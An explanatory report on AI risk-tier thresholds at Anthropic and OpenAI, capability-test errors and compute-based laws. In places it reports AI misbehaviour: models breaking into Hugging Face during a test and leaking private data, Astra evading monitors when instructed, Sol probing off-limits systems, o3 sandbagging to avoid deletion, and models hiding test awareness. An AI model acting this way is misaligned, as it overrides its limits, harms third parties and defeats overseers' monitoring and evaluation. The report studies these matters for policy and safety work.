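Anthropic still needs cut-offs after giving up the levels, and the one for automated AI research has been especially hard to define. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI doubles researchers' productivity or that it doubles the rate at which AI systems improve. Anthropic specified the second meaning in version 3.1, in April. That condition is probably harder to meet, because doubling the amount of research work does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

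In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computation and their methods become 3 times as efficient, which makes a 9-fold gain. Progress at double the rate fits two such years into one, so the year's gain is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, in version 3.4. It had been discussing a case in which AI progress holds steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Progress would then be dramatically faster than without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. It admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

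A company can now meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is to "observe or expect" progress at double the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

The words "or expect" soon mattered, because on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document published with the model) that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements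 can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. He also notes that the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when.

Some outsiders thought the company was late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Four days before the filing, Cotra concluded from the policy's wording and METR's findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

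Readers who still think in terms of "ASL-3 models" and "ASL-4 models" will misunderstand the November announcement. Anthropic did not name a model that had crossed the threshold, and crossing it cannot trigger ASL-4 because the policy no longer contains that level. The closest equivalent in version 2.2, AI R&D-5, would have required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have other AI systems search the logs for threats, test whether Claude behaves as intended, and produce Risk Reports with outside review. It must also hold back development if it cannot argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

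*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Since April, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when no rule requires it to. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

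## How OpenAI's High and Critical ratings have been disputed

OpenAI's ratings describe what a model can do, and each rating requires the company to take certain precautions. Critics have disputed both whether OpenAI took the required precautions and whether it rated a model correctly, each time about cybersecurity. In February 2026 they said OpenAI had treated a model as High but left out a required safeguard. In July they said a model seemed to have reached Critical without OpenAI acknowledging it. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating on 1 September, to GPT-6 Astra, and released the model two days later.

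### What the cybersecurity thresholds mean

The current definitions of High and Critical come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which deals only with "severe harm", meaning death or serious injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. The table gives the two abilities OpenAI lists for each rating. A model needs only one of them to qualify.

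| Rating | Abilities | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Security controls for the model, safeguards against misuse for outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Developing working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devising and executing novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

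A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened system has been strengthened against attack. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

The consequences of a High or Critical rating are less definite than they look. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" because OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which anyone would want at any level of danger. Read literally, the halt at Critical lasts until OpenAI has specified the new standards, and OpenAI decides when it has done that. OpenAI's separate rule on safeguards during development still applies.

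### Who decides

To rate a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests with passing scores it set in advance. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research such as expert testing. The group also uses "holistic judgment", so its finding does not depend on the scores alone.

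The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test a model or give an opinion, but they have no vote.

In August 2026, there was also a dispute over whether the team behind this work still existed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

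### How "high" changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, used the same words differently. It had four risk levels, from "low" to "critical", and OpenAI scored a model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could continue developing one only if that score was "high" or below.

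Since April 2025, a High rating has described only a model's ability, regardless of its safeguards. OpenAI can release a High model if it judges the safeguards good enough. Someone who learned the scale in 2023 could easily mistake such a release for a broken promise.

OpenAI had a good reason for the change. Under the old method, it repeated the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now calls "flawed". A model that refuses to answer in a test may still have the ability, and a user may find a way past the refusal. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately. But outsiders could compare a score with a fixed limit under the old rule, and now they have to evaluate an argument that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

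The press often turns "High capability" into "high risk". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having reached the "high" risk category. That would have been the right term in 2023, but under the present framework, risk depends on safeguards as well as capability. A High model with strong safeguards could therefore be less dangerous than a weaker model with none.

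OpenAI has encouraged the confusion between "High capability" and "High risk" by mixing the terms itself, so it is hard to blame journalists for doing the same. Its September 2025 *GPT-5-Codex system card* described the model as "High risk" in biology and, in the next sentence, as below "High capability" in cybersecurity. The company used "High risk" again for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

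OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had placed the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below that threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI studied past cyberattacks and concluded that those causing severe harm needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or escape notice. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

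GPT-5.3-Codex barely improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in two of the tests. It matched the older model on a set of professional hacking puzzles and scored 90% against 87% at exploiting flaws in web applications. OpenAI used the web test to measure consistency, and said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on that measure, so a three-point gap may have helped to separate a model below High from one treated as High. The clearest gain was in simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

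OpenAI considered these passes necessary for High but not sufficient. Its simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave it under realistic constraints. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

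This is precautionary classification, like Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's framework doesn't list it among the Safety Advisory Group's possible outcomes, which are a finding either way or more research. It is still a sensible response to mixed evidence, but it means "High" can be misread in the same way as "ASL-3".

### The missing safeguard

The dispute was about the safeguards against misalignment that a High rating requires for large-scale use inside OpenAI. The company was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed the activity afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which it has to show that its protections are good enough.

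In the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework and therefore California law. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Unclear wording in OpenAI's framework could expose the company to fines, possibly of millions of dollars.

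OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It said the model had completed the full review, and that indirect tests and the judgement of experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated the model had not shown long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

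The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding for or against OpenAI appears to have followed.

### Whether the wording was ambiguous

The framework's text gives OpenAI's position some support. In the entry for High cybersecurity, the description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and warns that a model with both abilities could get around the barriers and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. It is reasonable to think that OpenAI wrote the safeguard with that danger in mind.

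However, the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. An appendix also lists several arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, including that the model cannot act autonomously. So under the framework, a lack of autonomy seems to be a way to meet the requirement, but OpenAI treated it as a reason the requirement did not apply.

The distinction matters because, to use the argument in the appendix, OpenAI would be expected to show with tests of long-range autonomy that the model could not act as feared. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of this kind and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Autonomy was one of the main categories that OpenAI tracked in 2023, but the 2025 framework moved long-range autonomy to a list of topics for further research, with no threshold of its own.

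The system card also included some evidence suggesting long-range autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of security analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it much better at sabotage than earlier models, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. Neither finding proves long-range autonomy, because the government test involved analysing software rather than running an attack, and Apollo used short tasks in which it told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived anyone unprompted.

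The critics have the better reading of the framework, though OpenAI's is not absurd. OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy even though it could not reliably measure that either. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have applied the safeguards.

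### Whether a model reached Critical in July 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, rated the company's new models High in cybersecurity but not Critical. The two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out an autonomous attack from start to finish against a hardened target.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

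Several experts thought OpenAI's internal model met the definition of Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin as saying it "looks awfully like" the model met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought it did on a plain reading, because it had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

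Johnston also thought OpenAI could disagree because the framework refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and the exploits in the breach may not have covered the whole range. He suggested that a model might also have to show an exploit of the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The same sentence in the framework requires exploits in "many" hardened and critical systems, which a break-in at one company would not necessarily demonstrate.

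That doubt affects only one of the two routes to Critical. The other requires a model to devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. It does not mention severity. OpenAI's examples of novel operations include those that use new zero-days, so the July attack seems to qualify as novel. The models also had less direction than the definition allows, since nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that many copies of the model had pooled their work, whereas the definition concerns what "a model" can do. Both objections are reasonable, but OpenAI made neither. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, a spokesperson said only that the company was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

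The incident also revived the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. Johnston pointed out that the model in the Hugging Face breach clearly had such autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitoring it used for most internal coding work had not covered these tests. OpenAI might answer that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", but the dispute would then again be about wording.

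State officials focused on containment. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. The states did not rule on the rating.

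### Which model was responsible

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes most of the activity to the research model, which OpenAI built for internal use only and describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had a smaller part, reproducing one exploit and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

If that account is right, the incident does not show that OpenAI was wrong to rate Sol as High. Reproducing an exploit takes much less capability than planning and carrying out a whole attack, and Sol may have depended on what the other model had found. But the incident does weaken confidence in the tests behind the rating. OpenAI's framework already treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a score from a controlled test is weak evidence of what a model might achieve alongside a more capable one.

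Whether a model reached Critical is therefore mainly a question about the research model. OpenAI's August post gives no Preparedness Framework rating for that model, and possibly none existed. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers internal models only if they are significant agents that substantially advance the frontier, or if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that they could pose a severe risk. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A model that OpenAI does not plan to release can therefore go without a formal rating, even though the rules for Critical apply during development.

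### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI was more open about its next model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

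The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical, but the company stopped only part of the work. It paused Astra activities that did not meet new security requirements and let others continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, was still on hold on 18 August. The company restarted it on 28 August.

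Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how one reads it. OpenAI could say that the halt did not apply because it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. But in February it had treated "cannot rule out" as enough to bring in the safeguards against misuse for a High model. OpenAI could also say that it had met the condition for ending a halt by specifying new controls, but the framework contained no published Critical standard that outsiders could compare those controls with.

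In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra Critical using the 2025 definitions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for that decision. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account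 full control.

This is close to the deep access that Johnston had said might be necessary. One browser and one operating system may not amount to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have judged the evidence as a whole rather than checking each word of the definition. That is probably the right way to apply it, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on a strict reading of "all severity levels" for the model behind the July breach.

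OpenAI's plain-language summary of Critical is also looser than the definition. The summary describes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The definition rules out any human intervention, and it includes a severity condition that the summary omits.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The framework allows a release if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI judged that they did. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with cyber safeguards switched off. In that test, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems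 in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

Those results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is safer to deploy than its predecessor, but they do not show whether it is safe enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected by OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to evade them. OpenAI says it saw this evasion largely in tests that included such instructions, and that it relies mainly on the model's alignment, with monitoring as a further layer. Since OpenAI had already accepted the highest rating for Astra, outsiders mainly had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the framework sets no fixed standard for that.

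### The research model's missing rating

On 1 September OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", and two days later "our first model to reach the Critical level". If the research model had been capable enough for Critical in July, the first statement would still be true, because it is about OpenAI's decisions, but the second would be false. OpenAI's public statements on the incident and on Astra give no rating for the research model, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI assessed it and found it below Critical or never formally assessed it.

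The public evidence seems strong enough that OpenAI could not have ruled out a Critical rating for the research model, though it doesn't prove that the model was Critical. Whether Critical could be ruled out is the test OpenAI applied to Astra on 7 August. OpenAI showed similar caution with the research model when it quarantined the weights and delayed other training. Publishing a rating, even a provisional one, would have shown how OpenAI interprets its own definition. It would also have raised the question of whether the required halt should have begun in July.

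## Why capability tests can put a model in the wrong tier

A developer that wants to rate its model correctly can still get the tier wrong, because it cannot measure the most dangerous abilities directly. For example, no company will let its model attack a real power grid to see whether it could cripple one. Instead, the developer describes the threshold in words, picks proxy tests for the ability, scores the model on them, and interprets the scores. An error at any step can lead to the wrong tier. Many known errors make a model look weaker than it is, but some make it look stronger.

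### From a description to a rating

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025) sets out all these steps for one cybersecurity rating. OpenAI started from its written definition of High, which requires a model to automate attacks or the discovery of important vulnerabilities. It then ran the same three proxy tests that it later applied to GPT-5.3-Codex: capture-the-flag puzzles (hacking exercises in which the solver must find hidden text), attacks on web applications, and simulated networks. The model fell short on the puzzles and the web applications. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and recommended against a High rating.

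The written definition of the High tier was already unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described High as including models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Helping a skilled attacker is much easier than replacing one, so a developer that tests for automation but tells the public the tier covers assistance could score a model correctly on every test and still put it in too low a tier.

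The proxy tests also have gaps, which OpenAI lists. Capture-the-flag puzzles follow scripted paths and test isolated skills, so they can't show whether a model could run a whole campaign. The web test leaves out flaws in operating systems, which matter more to serious attackers. The simulated networks are undefended, and they have less clutter than real ones, which makes the best route easier to find. Because of these gaps, OpenAI does not treat passing all three tests as sufficient for High, but it assumes that passing them is necessary. A model that was excellent at breaking operating systems but poor at attacking web applications would fail the web test and stay below High.

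A proxy can also move in the opposite direction from the ability it stands for. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of biology tests. But in a trial of how much each model helped people, participants using Opus 4.6 did slightly worse and made slightly more critical errors.

### Weak elicitation

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't elicit its full abilities. Elicitation includes the instructions and tools they give the model and how long they let it work. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

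Much of the recent evidence concerns how long models are allowed to work. Testers limit this by capping tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long each task would take a skilled person. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 for the best current models, and by less for older ones. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest ones first. Those are the tasks most like the "end-to-end" attacks in OpenAI's definitions. In one simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a cap below 30 million tokens.

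Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger budgets than testers usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by the same amount on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They rose by only 0.3 points on the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large, and barely at all on the medical questions of HealthBench. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct, which nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. An attacker often gets that kind of feedback because an exploit either works or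 doesn't, so cybersecurity ratings are especially sensitive to the budget.

OpenAI and Irregular got very different results when they tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI let the model use "compaction", which allows it to continue a task after filling its working memory, and found a large improvement over earlier models. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction and rated the model's hacking abilities as similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. The model solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. The two testers also used different tests, so compaction may not explain the whole disagreement. METR tried compaction on its own tasks and saw no significant gain.

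The software around a model, known as its scaffold, can also affect its test scores. Anthropic more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on one AI research test by using an experimental scaffold instead of its standard one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without such details is really a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they obtained them.

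### How quickly a rating ages

A correct rating can become a poor guide to a developer's next model within months. OpenAI reported that scores on its capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company rated the November model below its High tier, but by 10 December it was planning as though each new model could reach that tier. In early February, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High.

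Some of the 49-point rise came from persistence. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin attributes the growing risk mainly to models' ability to work for extended periods. He says defended networks would easily catch the brute-force attacks this makes possible. The scores therefore probably rose faster than the danger to hardened targets, which is part of what the High threshold covers.

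AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, about half the doubling time it had estimated three months earlier. That figure depends on the 2.5-million-token cap. For models released over the past year, AISI finds a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. A developer that uses a low cap will underestimate its current model's capability and expect the next model to cross a threshold later than it will.

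### Tests that models have already solved or seen

Once models answer nearly everything on a test correctly, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each. Anthropic said it could no longer use its existing cybersecurity benchmarks to track progress.

When a model saturates capability tests, its developer has to rely on human judgement to assign a tier. Anthropic could easily rule out the next tier for models that scored below certain thresholds on AI research tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those thresholds. The company relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, but some thought it could with sufficiently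 powerful ones. The panel was small and had an interest in the result, and its answer depended on tools that nobody had yet built.

Contamination, the presence of a test's answers in the training data, usually inflates scores because a model can repeat the answers without having the ability being tested. Developers filter their data to prevent this, but Anthropic concedes that the filtering "is not an exact science".

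GPT-6 Astra's perfect score at writing exploits raised both problems, and OpenAI responded with a new test of 20 recent flaws. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and were disclosed between June and August 2026. Each flaw is worth five percentage points, so the test is too coarse to measure small differences. It will also become less useful as descriptions of the flaws spread online and enter the training data of later models. Astra used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which is better evidence of its ability because it could hardly have memorised them.

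Shortcuts can inflate scores too. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got through one of OpenAI's simulated networks partly by exploiting a setup mistake, and OpenAI recorded only a partial pass. AISI staff read the records of its published capability tests to check for cheating. AISI says it knows of no successful cheating in those results, though its staff could have missed some.

### Models that recognise a test

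Tests predict real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Frontier models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 746 records of AI activity to 12 models, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about where a record came from and combined the answers into a score for how much the record seemed like a test. Given one record of each kind, the models would score the test higher about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

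Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer that looked for such remarks would have concluded that models were recognising tests less often.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is real awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently in their internal activity. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that detectors that rely on such differences respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. If so, some of the apparent awareness is only a reaction to the benchmark format.

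Recognising a test does not necessarily change the result, either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detecting a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially. The concern for tier labels is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to O'Brien, OpenAI's o3 model worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test but submitted a failing set after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform undetected. Both situations were designed to provoke sandbagging, so the results show that it could hide a dangerous ability, but not that it has put any model in the wrong tier.

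### How a safety margin changes the odds

Suppose a tier begins at an ability of 70 and a model's true ability is 72, so it belongs in that tier. Tests underestimate ability by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The model will therefore score 67 on average, 0.75 standard deviations below the threshold. If the errors are normally distributed, it scores under 70 about 77% of the time, and an honest developer puts it in the lower tier. A developer can allow for these errors by setting the cut-off for the test score below 70.

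The table gives the chance that a model ends up in the higher tier under three cut-offs.

| True ability | Cut-off 70 | Cut-off 65 | Cut-off 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (belongs in the tier) | 23% | 69% | 89% |
| 66 (does not belong) | 1% | 16% | 40% |
| 60 (does not belong) | under 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

Lowering the cut-off to 65 corrects for the average error, but individual results vary, so the test still misses the model of ability 72 almost a third of the time. A cut-off of 62 identifies that model about 89% of the time and wrongly includes a model of ability 60 only about 4% of the time.

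Repeating the same test doesn't help if the developer keeps the cut-off at 70. Averaging four independent results would halve the standard deviation to 2, but the expected score would still be 67, so the chance of missing the model would rise from 77% to 93%. Only better elicitation would bring the expected score closer to the model's true capability.

The right margin depends on the size of the testing error, which the developer can only estimate. If testing actually underestimated the model by 10 points, the cut-off of 62 would catch it only half the time. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets suggests that a margin chosen for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

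### Whether precaution blurs the tier

Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex as High both worked like a lowered cut-off. One objection to precautionary classification is that the label stops identifying models that have the ability. With a cut-off of 62, a model of ability 66 is placed in the higher tier 40% of the time, and nobody can tell from the label that it is less capable than a model of ability 72. If a developer treats every new model as High because it can't rule out that rating, the label mostly indicates that the model is recent.

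Wrongly including a model in a high tier also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Users of a less capable model would face similar disruptions for less benefit if its developer put it in the same tier.

These drawbacks are small next to the severe harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent. Missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one, so a low cut-off makes sense even if it produces many false alarms. The developer can limit the blurring by stating whether it found the ability or merely failed to rule it out. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.3-Codex, though press coverage omitted the distinction.

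Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating AI research, but still prepared a report on the risk of sabotage to the standard that crossing the threshold would have required. This avoided relying on a judgement Anthropic considered uncertain, without changing what the label meant. It was relatively easy because the model already had the other required safeguard, ASL-3 security, and only the report had to be added. The choice would be much harder if the next tier required years of security work.

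## How laws sort AI systems into tiers

Lawmakers mostly sort AI systems by the computation used in training or by intended use. They rarely use capability tests, which even OpenAI and Anthropic struggle to interpret. The European Union and California apply the computation measure to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For systems built for a particular task, the EU's AI Act sets duties by intended use, so a program that ranks job applicants is subject to more of them than one that recommends films.

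Sorting AI systems by computation gives a definite result, but computation is a poorer guide to a model's abilities each year. Sorting them by use is more closely tied to the harm that lawmakers worry about, but it relies much more on the judgement of the company selling the system.

### The two compute lines

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

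California's compute threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or started to. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. They must also publish a transparency report for each frontier model they release. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers that meet only the compute condition publish a simpler report, and the bill sets no particular standard for managing the risks, requiring only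 that developers explain whether and how they do it.

California's Attorney General enforces the law. A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a misleading statement about its risks. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the duty to follow the framework. Smaller frontier developers do not face this penalty, however capable their models are.

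### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter, for a total of about six.

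Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 100 billion | 170 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
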